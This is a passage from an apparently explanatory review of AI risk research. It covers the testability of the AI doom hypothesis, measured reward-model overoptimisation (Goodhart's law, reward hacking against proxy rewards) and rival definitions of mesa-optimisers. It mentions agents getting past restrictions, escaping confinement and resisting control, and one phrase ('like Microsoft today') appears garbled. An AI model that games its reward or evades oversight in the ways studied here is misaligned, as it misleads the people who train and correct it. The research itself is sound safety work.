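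*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) concerns one such part, the assumption that human values are fragile. Values are fragile if optimising the world for a slightly altered description of them produces a world worthless by the original description. Mathematicians can study this without modelling an agent that copies itself or escapes confinement. To study A4, engineers can test whether an agent gets around a particular restriction, which requires no theory of human values.

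The results still have to be combined, and the premises may not be independent. "Stay inside the circle" is an attempt to specify what we want, so it can fail for the same reasons a goal can. Suppose each of the four premises has an 80 per cent chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 41 per cent. If they are not, that chance could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, and studying each premise separately would not narrow the range.

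Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes a related difficulty with estimating the probability of doom. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists estimated quantities such as the hospitalisation rate and the overall fatality rate, and could compare their estimates with the number of deaths. AI researchers can measure how often current alignment techniques fail, or when a model deceives its users. But turning these findings into a 15 per cent chance of extinction requires judgements about events without precedent, and the result can't be checked in the same way.

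Splitting the argument into its four premises helps its critics more than its defenders, because the argument needs all four. Critics can defeat it with strong evidence against any one premise, although the hypothesis could still be true for another reason. Defenders have to support every premise and show that all four hold at once for the same agent.

### Experiments without a solution

Kovarik and colleagues point out that an environment too complex to solve could still serve as a testbed. Researchers could give an agent different goals in a detailed simulated world and see whether the simulated people survive. Engineers similarly test model aircraft in wind tunnels without solving the equations of airflow exactly.

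Such a testbed would be difficult to build safely. To include A4, the experiment must use an agent that can get past its restrictions, which may be dangerous. One option is to put breakable restrictions inside the simulation and secure ones around it, but the outer restrictions become less certain to hold as agents become more capable.

No finite experiment could refute the weak version of the hypothesis, because if the simulated people survive, a defender can always reply that the agent did not optimise hard enough. A quantitative version would be testable. For example, it might predict that half the simulated populations will die out by the time the agent has ten times as much computing power. If nearly all of them survived, that would count against it.

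### Does an untestable claim deserve less belief?

Some critics think that untestable claims should not be taken seriously. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs an argument by the investor Marc Andreessen, who regards claims about AI destroying humanity as unfounded speculation. Two of his premises are that claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.

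Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a more detailed case against a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which predicts that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the question. They argue that a theory about how training shapes AI should also make predictions about existing systems, and that the book's theory does not. They do not demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. If a colleague brings home-made cookies to the office, a plot to poison everyone would explain it as well as generosity would, but we don't suspect a plot without specific evidence.

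This is a good objection to a confident forecast, but it applies less directly to the weak hypothesis, which does not predict what any actual system will do. Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that the danger would stay hidden. They expect a long intermediate stage in which AI systems, like Microsoft today, can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world. If weaker systems fail for the same reasons as stronger ones, ordinary methods would reveal the risk during this stage, before it became fatal.

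The lack of a formal proof is evidence against the risk only to the extent that we would expect to have a proof if the risk were real. Suppose someone starts with a 50 per cent estimate of the risk and thinks researchers would have had a 90 per cent chance of proving a real risk by now. The absence of a proof should lower the estimate to about 9 per cent. If the chance of a proof was only 5 per cent, the estimate should fall only to about 49 per cent. Kovarik and colleagues' argument, if correct, is a reason to think the chance of a proof was closer to the lower figure, but it gives no reason to raise the estimate above 50 per cent.

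Untestability also can't make both a claim and its denial less likely. The claim that extreme optimisation would be harmless for most goals is about as hard to test as the claim that it would be deadly, so the difficulty of testing them is not a reason to believe one over the other.

In June 2024, Vojta Kovarik asked on the forum LessWrong when "unfalsifiable implies false" is incorrect. He wanted examples of theories that we now know to be true but that people in another time or place could not have tested. His best example was Newton's theory of gravity, for people who had always lived in an underground bunker. They would see things fall but would never see two objects attract each other. A reader replied that people in the bunker could measure the attraction between heavy balls, as Henry Cavendish did in the 1790s, and Kovarik conceded that this weakened the example.

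A better suggestion involves astronomers living about 100 billion years from now. The expansion of the universe will have carried distant galaxies out of sight by then, so these astronomers will have no way to confirm that those galaxies exist, and their evidence will suggest that all matter is in one place.

*Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* notes that for most of atomic theory's history, its supporters held that atoms were far too small to detect, so no observation could disprove their existence. The essay treats this as a real weakness, but not as a reason to class atoms with the invisible spirits of nineteenth-century spiritualism.

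Atoms show that an untestable claim can be true, but not that such claims are often true. We remember atoms because they turned out to exist, and a fair count of untestable claims would also include spirits. Atomic theory also became testable while atoms were still invisible, because their effects could be measured. In 1905, Albert Einstein calculated how far tiny grains in water should drift if molecules were hitting them, and Jean Perrin confirmed the prediction with a microscope a few years later.

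## Experiments in which the true objective is known

To measure Goodhart's law in a language model, researchers have to supply a true objective themselves. They usually use a large reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judgement. They label pairs of responses using its scores and train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on those labels. They then optimise a language model against the proxy and score its responses with the gold model. This lets them calculate the discrepancy between the proxy and the true objective for any response, which developers cannot do in ordinary training.

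Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human ratings. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better, and kept a tenth of them for testing. They optimised against each proxy in two ways, using best-of-n sampling and the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO.

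One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the response that a small proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the top response was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Because results for single prompts are this erratic, the researchers averaged over many prompts.

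### Two fitted curves

On average, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let the starting policy's average gold score be zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

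The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at α²/(4β) = 1, when d = α/(2β) = 2. The KL divergence there is 4, which corresponds to about 147 samples. The score returns to zero at d = 4, or about 24 million samples. Between those two points, drawing more samples makes the chosen answer worse on average, though still better than an ordinary sample.

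The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at about 2.7, where the gold score is 1.36, and the score returns to zero at about 7.4. For any α and β, this curve reaches zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of its peak, and the best-of-n curve does so at twice the distance of its peak. The reinforcement-learning formula is probably wrong very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

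Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same rise and fall in gold score. Best-of-n only picks among the starting policy's responses, while each step of reinforcement learning builds on the policy from the previous step. The two methods look more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. KL divergence is therefore a poor scale for comparing optimisation pressure between methods, even though it gives regular curves within each.

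Larger proxies gave better results. β shrank smoothly as the number of parameters grew, and for reinforcement learning the same value of α worked for every size. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Quadrupling the number of comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons did not change it.

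Two other results were less expected. When the policy was a language model with 6 billion parameters, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as when it had 1.2 billion. The larger policy therefore did not exploit the proxy any faster, though the researchers tried only two sizes. It gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

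### Predictions beyond the fit

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores accurately. Few results about Goodhart's law have passed a test of this kind. However, d rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2 over this range, because it grows very slowly with n. The reinforcement-learning formula also extrapolated well from low to high divergence, but the researchers had already seen the high-divergence data when they chose it. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

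Gao and colleagues also predicted, but did not test, the effect of collecting new human ratings partway through training and fitting a new reward model to them, as developers often do. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay the same throughout, the final gold score should be βd ln k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two would add 0.69βd, but going from three to four would add only 0.29βd.

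Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and much smaller proxies and policies. The fall in gold score shrank from round to round but never quite disappeared, and for most methods the gains levelled off after the third round. This agrees with the general shape of the prediction but does not confirm the formula, because the reward models became harder to exploit in later rounds, so β was probably not constant. Training each new reward model on the data from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Policies that continued from the previous round instead of starting afresh often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

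### Other methods and newer models

"Direct alignment" methods train a policy without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses recorded preferences to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting policy. These methods have no proxy score to exploit, so one might expect them to avoid overoptimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two similar methods on models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged whether each summary was better than one by a human. The win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and many runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The largest model trained with IPO, one of the two similar methods, showed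 little or no fall. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, so the data do not favour either one.

A common remedy is to score each response with several reward models and use the average or the lowest score. According to Wolf and colleagues, averaging had brought only limited improvements in earlier work. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) suggests this is probably because all the reward models may overrate the same unfamiliar response. Its method steers the language model away from words that were unlikely under the policy that produced the original data. With this method, gold and proxy scores both kept rising for every model size tested, even at KL divergences where an ordinary penalty no longer prevented overoptimisation.

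This experiment intervenes on a supposed cause of the fall. Gao and colleagues had attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that an optimised policy writes text unlike anything in the proxy's training data. If that is right, a policy that avoids such text should show no fall. This one showed none during the experiment, though a fall might still have appeared in a longer run.

KL divergence can be misleading even within a single method. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning that rewards varied output instead of closeness to the starting policy. A model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely at KL divergences that did not cause severe overoptimisation in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. A developer therefore could not have relied on a limit found to be safe for one of these models when training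 another.

A more accurate proxy can be worse to optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, then used their verdicts to train other models to write stories. Some judges reasoned before answering, and others gave only a verdict. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, the gold judge, stood in for the true objective. The judges that reasoned agreed with it more often on human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained by verdict-only judges reached a higher peak under the gold judge.

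In one run, a judge that reasoned agreed with the gold model on about 83 per cent of test pairs. The policy trained on its verdicts rose to a gold rating of 803, on a scale like the one used for chess players, and then fell to 501. An untrained version of the same judge agreed with the gold model on only 60 per cent of pairs, but the policy trained on its verdicts ended higher, at 542. A judge's accuracy on ordinary stories therefore seems to be a poor guide to how it will rate stories written to score well with it.

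The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less certain. They differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold model was also a verdict-only judge, so it may have shared some preferences with the verdict-only proxies. Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a different judge, but the results were inconclusive.

### Doing worse than a reference policy

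The gold score can fall from its peak and still be higher than it was before optimisation. In the best-of-n example above, a developer who draws 10,000 samples gets a gold score of about 0.8, which is below the peak but much better than the score with no optimisation.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses "reward hacking" only for the worse of these outcomes. It starts with a reference policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This rules out, for example, the true reward multiplied by −1, which nobody would choose as a proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Skalse and colleagues' definition, by contrast, makes nearly every imperfect proxy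 hackable.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true objective is to keep everyone's total commuting time short, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate when people drive normally. But the self-driving cars optimised for the proxy block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway speeds up while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

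gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, Σ μ(x)²/μ₀(x) − 1, where μ(x) and μ₀(x) are how often the new policy and the reference policy take a given action in a given state. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation. If χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may have fallen.

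Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend a penalty based on χ² divergence instead of KL divergence. The two differ most for rare behaviour. In the earlier example of catastrophic Goodhart, a policy raised the chance of an extreme score from one in a billion to 1 per cent at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Its χ² divergence is about 100,000, so a χ² penalty on the exploit would have been very large.

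The penalty also applies to how often the policy reaches each situation, not just to the actions it chooses there. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

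| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |

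Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the reference policy. The usual KL penalty prevented most of the damage but gave almost no improvement in the pandemic simulation and none in glucose control. The χ² penalty on visits improved on the reference policy in every environment. For the language model, a whole response counts as one action, so penalising visits is the same as penalising actions. The advantage of χ² over KL there (16.94 against 16.81) is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the evidence for the new penalty comes mostly from the simulations.

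These figures also use the best penalty strength for each method, chosen using the true reward, and a developer would not have the true reward. The theorem suggests a strength that depends on r, which a developer could estimate by asking people to rate a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. This is much easier than rating the strange behaviour that optimisation finds.

### The gold model is also a proxy

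Laidlaw and colleagues avoided training the language model on its "true" reward because they found that enough optimisation could exploit the gold model too. The design measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not between the gold model and people. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Since the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, it can also learn the gold model's mistakes, and the experiment will not detect any failure that the two share.

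The 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories agreed with Reddit votes on 79 per cent of pairs of human-written stories, but its accuracy on stories from optimised policies is unknown. Other reward models are much less reliable. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tested ten that researchers had used or could use for alignment, and some were barely better than guessing. One model's scores also agreed poorly with human scores, while those of the largest model tested agreed reasonably well. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to clean and relabel the data, so the test itself relied partly on a model's judgement.

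One alternative is to split a set of human preferences in half, train a reward model on each half, then optimise against one model and test with the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this design. Both models learn directly from people, but they will share any bias the raters have.

A better check is to use questions with known answers, so that accuracy can be measured without a gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on only four. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

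Accuracy on a smaller set of 84 examples dropped from 50 to 33 per cent across three checkpoints in the first tenth of training, while the recorded KL divergence reached only 0.007. Training software often records KL divergence per token instead of per response, so this number may not be comparable with those in the gold-model experiments.

### Where theory and measurement disagree

The statistical model in which the goal and the discrepancy are independent and normal predicts that the gold score never falls, and every measured curve with a peak contradicts this. In that model, the largest of n normal draws grows roughly as √(2 ln n) and the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1, so the gold score under best-of-n should rise roughly in proportion to d, which would make β zero in the fitted formula.

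Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive the rising part of the curve in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that true rewards are independent and normal and that the chooser knows only the results of M comparisons. They prove that the expected gain cannot exceed √(2K) standard deviations, where K is the KL divergence. The gain also cannot exceed √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however large K becomes, where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

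Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with √(ln M), as predicted. More data therefore improves the peak score slowly, since raising M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, ln M without the square root fitted about as well, but with the larger proxies and noiseless labels the predicted form fitted significantly better. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a policy.

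This theory explains the height of the peak but not the fall after it. In the proof's construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. Optimising such an estimate harder may stop helping, but it never lowers the expected true reward. Optimising a real reward model can lower it because the model is not the best possible estimate, especially for responses unlike those in its training data.

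If optimisation only favours responses with higher proxy scores, and the proxy's errors are independent of the goal, then even heavy-tailed errors can only bring the gold score back to its starting average. The unpenalised language model in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment ended far below its starting score, which supports Kwa and colleagues' suspicion that the errors depend on the goal. A formal model with a fixed set of options may also be the wrong description of reinforcement learning, which produces text that the starting policy would almost never write.

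The fitted best-of-n formula has the opposite problem, because it predicts a loss without limit. As n grows, the program becomes increasingly likely to return the possible response with the highest proxy score. For a given prompt and a limited response length, that response has a fixed gold score, so the real curve must eventually level off, although the data up to n = 60,000 do not show where.

The gold-model design would allow a more direct test of the statistical theory, since researchers can obtain both scores for every response. They could use the first 1,000 samples for each prompt to estimate how the proxy's errors vary with the gold score, calculate from this where the average gold score should peak, and check the prediction with 60,000 samples. Gao and colleagues instead fitted β to the curves. Their successful extrapolation is good evidence that the fall is regular, but it would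 have succeeded whether heavy tails, dependent errors or unfamiliar text caused the fall.

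## Competing definitions of a mesa-optimiser

Researchers could measure Goodhart's law in the gold-model experiments because a program could score both objectives. Nobody writes down a mesa-objective, so researchers have to find it inside a trained network before they can compare it with the base objective. Finding it requires a definition of an optimiser, and the proposed definitions classify even simple systems differently.

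### Search with an explicit objective

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for the elements that do best by an objective "explicitly represented" inside the system. These elements may be outputs, plans, policies or strategies. A mesa-optimiser is a model that training has turned into an optimiser. The term refers to the whole network, not to a part of it that has become a separate agent.

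For example, a chess program that looks several moves ahead, rates the resulting positions and plays the move with the best rating is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching.

Hubinger and colleagues also distinguish the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. If trivial objectives count, every object has a behavioural objective. A bottle cap's would be to behave like a bottle cap. They assume that internal search makes behaviour more coherent, but admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence. Their concern is systems that coherently pursue unsafe goals. If systems can do this without search, their definition leaves out some of the dangerous ones.

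### When training should produce an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favour search when tasks vary a lot. In their toy model, one bit of optimisation halves the number of options that remain. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of task, each of which needs a completely different policy. If training spends f(x) bits on building a network that can do x bits of search on every task, it divides the remaining bits among the tasks, and each task receives a total of

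(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose each bit of search takes 1,000 bits of training. With 10 kinds of task, those 1,000 bits could instead go to ready-made responses, giving each kind 100 bits, far more than the one bit from search. With a million kinds, each would get only 0.001 bits, so search is better. The two options are equal at 1,000 kinds. The model somewhat overstates the advantage of search, because it assumes that no ready-made response works for more than one kind of task.

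Other conditions should make search more likely. A preference for simple models helps, because a short program that can solve any maze may take less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. Memory helps because it lets a network save intermediate results. Training a model to predict people may help too, since a model that can reason about how humans pursue goals could use the same reasoning to pursue its own. A penalty on computing time should make search less likely. Even where search would be useful, gradient descent may never find it, because it improves a network in small steps and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance at all.

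Hubinger and colleagues offered these conditions as theory and gave no example of a network that met them. They wrote that there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimiser, which would make it hard to tell whether a given model was one. They were confident only about extreme cases, such as a table storing the right output for every input, which can never be a mesa-optimiser. Most of their discussion concerns reinforcement learning, but Hanada now applies the term to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word.

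### Definitions based on behaviour

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimisation without mentioning search. An optimising system tends to move from a large set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It starts at x = 1 and repeatedly changes x to make (x² − 2)² smaller. If someone changes x to 3 while the program is running, it still ends at √2. A negative number such as −3 leads to −√2 instead, so the basin does not include every starting number, although Flint writes that any will do.

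A tree is also an optimising system, because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. Billiard balls in motion are not, since moving one changes where they all come to rest. The bottle cap is not one either, because the water is already in its target state and a spilled drop does not return.

This definition applies to whole systems, and Flint thinks the question of which part does the optimising often has no answer. A person needs a liver to earn money, but it would be odd to describe the liver as an optimiser of wealth. Treating the system as a whole avoids some confusion but makes the definition hard to use for mesa-optimisation, where we want to know whether the network itself has an objective. The definition also excludes some programs that solve optimisation problems, such as one that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving a single equation, because they have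 no intermediate estimate to correct.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of the same behaviour. A device follows a rule for reacting to its inputs, while an agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. If both descriptions are equally plausible at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

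They tried this on a triangle that moved around a gridworld containing four coloured balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves were about 940 times as likely under the agent description as under the device description. When it ran in circles, the device description was overwhelmingly better. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

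Orseau and colleagues regard a thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is cold" is about as short as "keep the room near this temperature". They also discuss AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without any tree search. A description that lists the network's weights would be very long, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. A network can therefore be an agent in their sense without being an optimiser in the 2019 sense.

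The result depends on which goals and rules the tester includes. The gridworld test allowed only four goals, one for each balloon. If the triangle had headed directly for an empty corner, none of these goals would have explained its path well.

### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The paper argues that observed behaviour is not enough to identify an agent. In its example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as an agent could, but the rock is not an agent because it would stay the same if someone widened the pipe.

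Their main example is a mouse on ice that can choose to go left or right. It goes the way it chose 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If experimenters put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time, these chances swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will start to choose left. By changing one part of the environment at a time and seeing which changes alter the mouse's policy, experimenters can work out what it is trying to get.

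A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only if we include its designers, who would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler. For the same reason, they do not generally count a policy as an agent once its training has finished, but they do count the policy together with the training process.

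That is awkward for the study of mesa-optimisation, which is about whether a trained model has its own goal apart from the training process. However, some trained models can adapt without further training. For example, a language model with fixed weights may choose a different plan when told in its prompt that a tool now works differently.

The method also requires someone to divide the variables into those that describe what happens, such as where the mouse goes, and those that describe how it happens, such as how slippery the ice is. Ryan Carey, commenting on Zac Kenton's 2022 forum post about the paper, notes that the definition works well when the variables divide neatly.

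### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming it has a particular goal than by assuming it acts at random. If the system can see the state S of its environment and chooses an action D, the measure is

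MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(D | S) − ln(1/k))],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions and k is the number of actions available at each. The model policy π_β is as random as it can be for a given level of success at the goal, and β sets that level. Choosing the best β means that a clumsy system can still count as somewhat goal-directed.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model predicts this rate, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. For a model that assumes random choice, the average is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG for getting cheese. The MEG would be 0.69 for a mouse that always finds the cheese and 0 for one that moves at random.

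MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small gridworld with a cliff. As they made the policy more random, its MEG fell. MEG for the stated goal also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal.

The result depends heavily on which variables one measures. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation, such as a bottle cap, is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. A tester would have to choose an outcome of the text instead, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. If the model's real goal concerns a variable that nobody measured, its MEG may be misleadingly low.

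### Heuristics and gradient steps

The forum post *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues that trained networks probably use many rules of thumb that approximate a search or skip parts of it, so researchers who look for a separate search module are unlikely to find one. A chess grandmaster with one second to move is similar. She can't work through the possible replies, so she relies on heuristics she developed partly through years of slower analysis.

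Part of the argument is that a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. Repeating a clean search algorithm in layer after layer would waste space better used for heuristics. If this is right, mesa-optimisation comes in degrees, and GPT-4 does somewhat more of it than GPT-3.

This looser view is hard to refute as it stands, because almost any capable network will contain something that resembles a step of search. But *Clarifying mesa-optimization* also makes more specific predictions. For example, it predicts that a network trained on small knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit) will not learn the step-by-step algorithms that programmers use. One commenter expected a network with enough layers to learn one of these algorithms, so an experiment could distinguish the two views.

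Johannes von Oswald and colleagues use "mesa-optimisation" more narrowly, for a transformer that carries out optimisation steps on a regression problem while it processes a prompt. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then the number 3. The network could represent a slope w, start it at 0 and improve it in each layer by the rule

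new w = w + 0.1 × Σ x(y − wx).

The slope w becomes 1 after one step and 1.5 after two, so the prediction for an input of 3 rises from 0 to 3 to 4.5, approaching 6. The network's own weights do not change, because w exists only in the temporary values that one layer passes to the next.

This process searches among slopes for one that fits the examples, so it arguably meets the 2019 definition. A sceptic could object that the rule never calculates the loss it reduces, so the objective may not be "explicitly represented". The objective concerns only the examples in the prompt, and a better fit usually helps with the prediction task the network was trained on. A network could therefore be a mesa-optimiser in this sense without giving us reason to worry.

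### Search in written reasoning

Language models can also search by writing out their reasoning. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest way to reach a city, and the model lists three routes that cost £40, £35 and £50, then picks the second. The text contains a set of options and an objective. But the model writes one token at a time, and ordinary software feeds each token back as input, so no single pass through the network has to contain the search.

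Whether this is mesa-optimisation in the 2019 sense depends on what we count as the system. If we count only the network, the answer is unclear. If we also count the text and the software, the system easily meets the definition of an optimiser, although people wrote the loop that makes the search possible. Written reasoning also lets the network save intermediate results, which is one of the conditions Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour search.

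The user supplied the objective in this example. Training may have taught the model to pursue whatever goal is in the prompt. If so, the model has no single mesa-objective to compare with the base objective, and the original worry would concern a goal that affects the model's choices without appearing in the prompt.

A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces its answer. A tester could change the second price in that reasoning to £60 and let the model continue. If it then picks the £40 route, the written comparison probably affects the choice. If it still picks the second route, something other than the written comparison is affecting the choice.

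*Clarifying mesa-optimization* ranks three worrying cases by how far ahead the system can plan, since a system that cannot make long plans is unlikely to cause a catastrophe even if it has the wrong goal. The mildest case is step-by-step reasoning. The next is a model that keeps its plans in an external memory, and the most serious is an AI system that simulates large parts of the world and searches for the future it rates highest.

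### The same systems under each definition

The table applies the definitions to six systems. Orseau et al. and Kenton et al. discuss the thermostat, and Hubinger et al. discuss stored tables in general. Most of the other entries extend the definitions to cases their proponents did not consider.

| System | Internal search (2019) | Reaches its target despite disturbance | Agent or device | Adapts to new consequences | MEG | Search-like heuristics | Regression while reading a prompt |
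|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, with its heater and room | Borderline | Only with its designers | High for room temperature | No | No |
| Stored table of perfect chess moves | No | Yes, with the board | Agent | No | High for the result of the game | Unclear | No |
| Tree-search program written by people | An optimiser, but not a mesa-optimiser | Yes | Agent | Yes, if it gets the new rules | High for the result of the game | An optimiser, but not a mesa-optimiser | No |
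| Network that plans in its hidden state | Yes | Yes, if competent | Agent, if competent | If it can detect the change | High, if competent | Yes | No |
| Transformer that performs gradient steps | Arguably | Partly | Borderline | Only with its training process | High for accurate predictions | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that searches in written reasoning | Depends on what counts as the system | Often | Agent, if a goal explains its actions | Often, if someone tells it | Depends on the outcome measured | Yes | Not for this reason |

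The two chess programs explain much of the disagreement. They could play the same moves, so any definition based only on behaviour has to treat them alike. But if someone changes the rules, the tree-search program can look ahead using the new rules, while the table still contains the best moves for the old ones. Hubinger and colleagues care about internal structure because it should help predict behaviour in such unfamiliar situations.

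The comparison is less of a problem for behavioural definitions in practice, because chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions and no computer could store a perfect move for each. A program that plays well from a great many random positions must use a more compact method. However, that method could be a large set of heuristics, so good play does not show that the program searches.

A separate question is where the thermostat's goal comes from. It keeps the room warm because its designers wanted a warm room. That goal is included if we ask what the whole arrangement tends to do, but not if we ask what the thermostat could do if conditions changed.

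### Recent formal proposals

Maier and colleagues note that some people use "inner misalignment" for any difference between the best possible solution to a training problem and the model that training actually produces. They divide the difference in loss into three parts:

trained loss − best possible loss = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error.

Suppose the best possible classifier would get 2 per cent of pictures wrong. The best one that the network could represent gets 3 per cent wrong, the one that best fits the limited training data gets 5 per cent wrong, and the trained network gets 6 per cent wrong because training stopped early. The trained network's error rate is 4 percentage points higher than the best possible classifier's, made up of an approximation error of 1, an estimation error of 2 and an optimisation error of 1.

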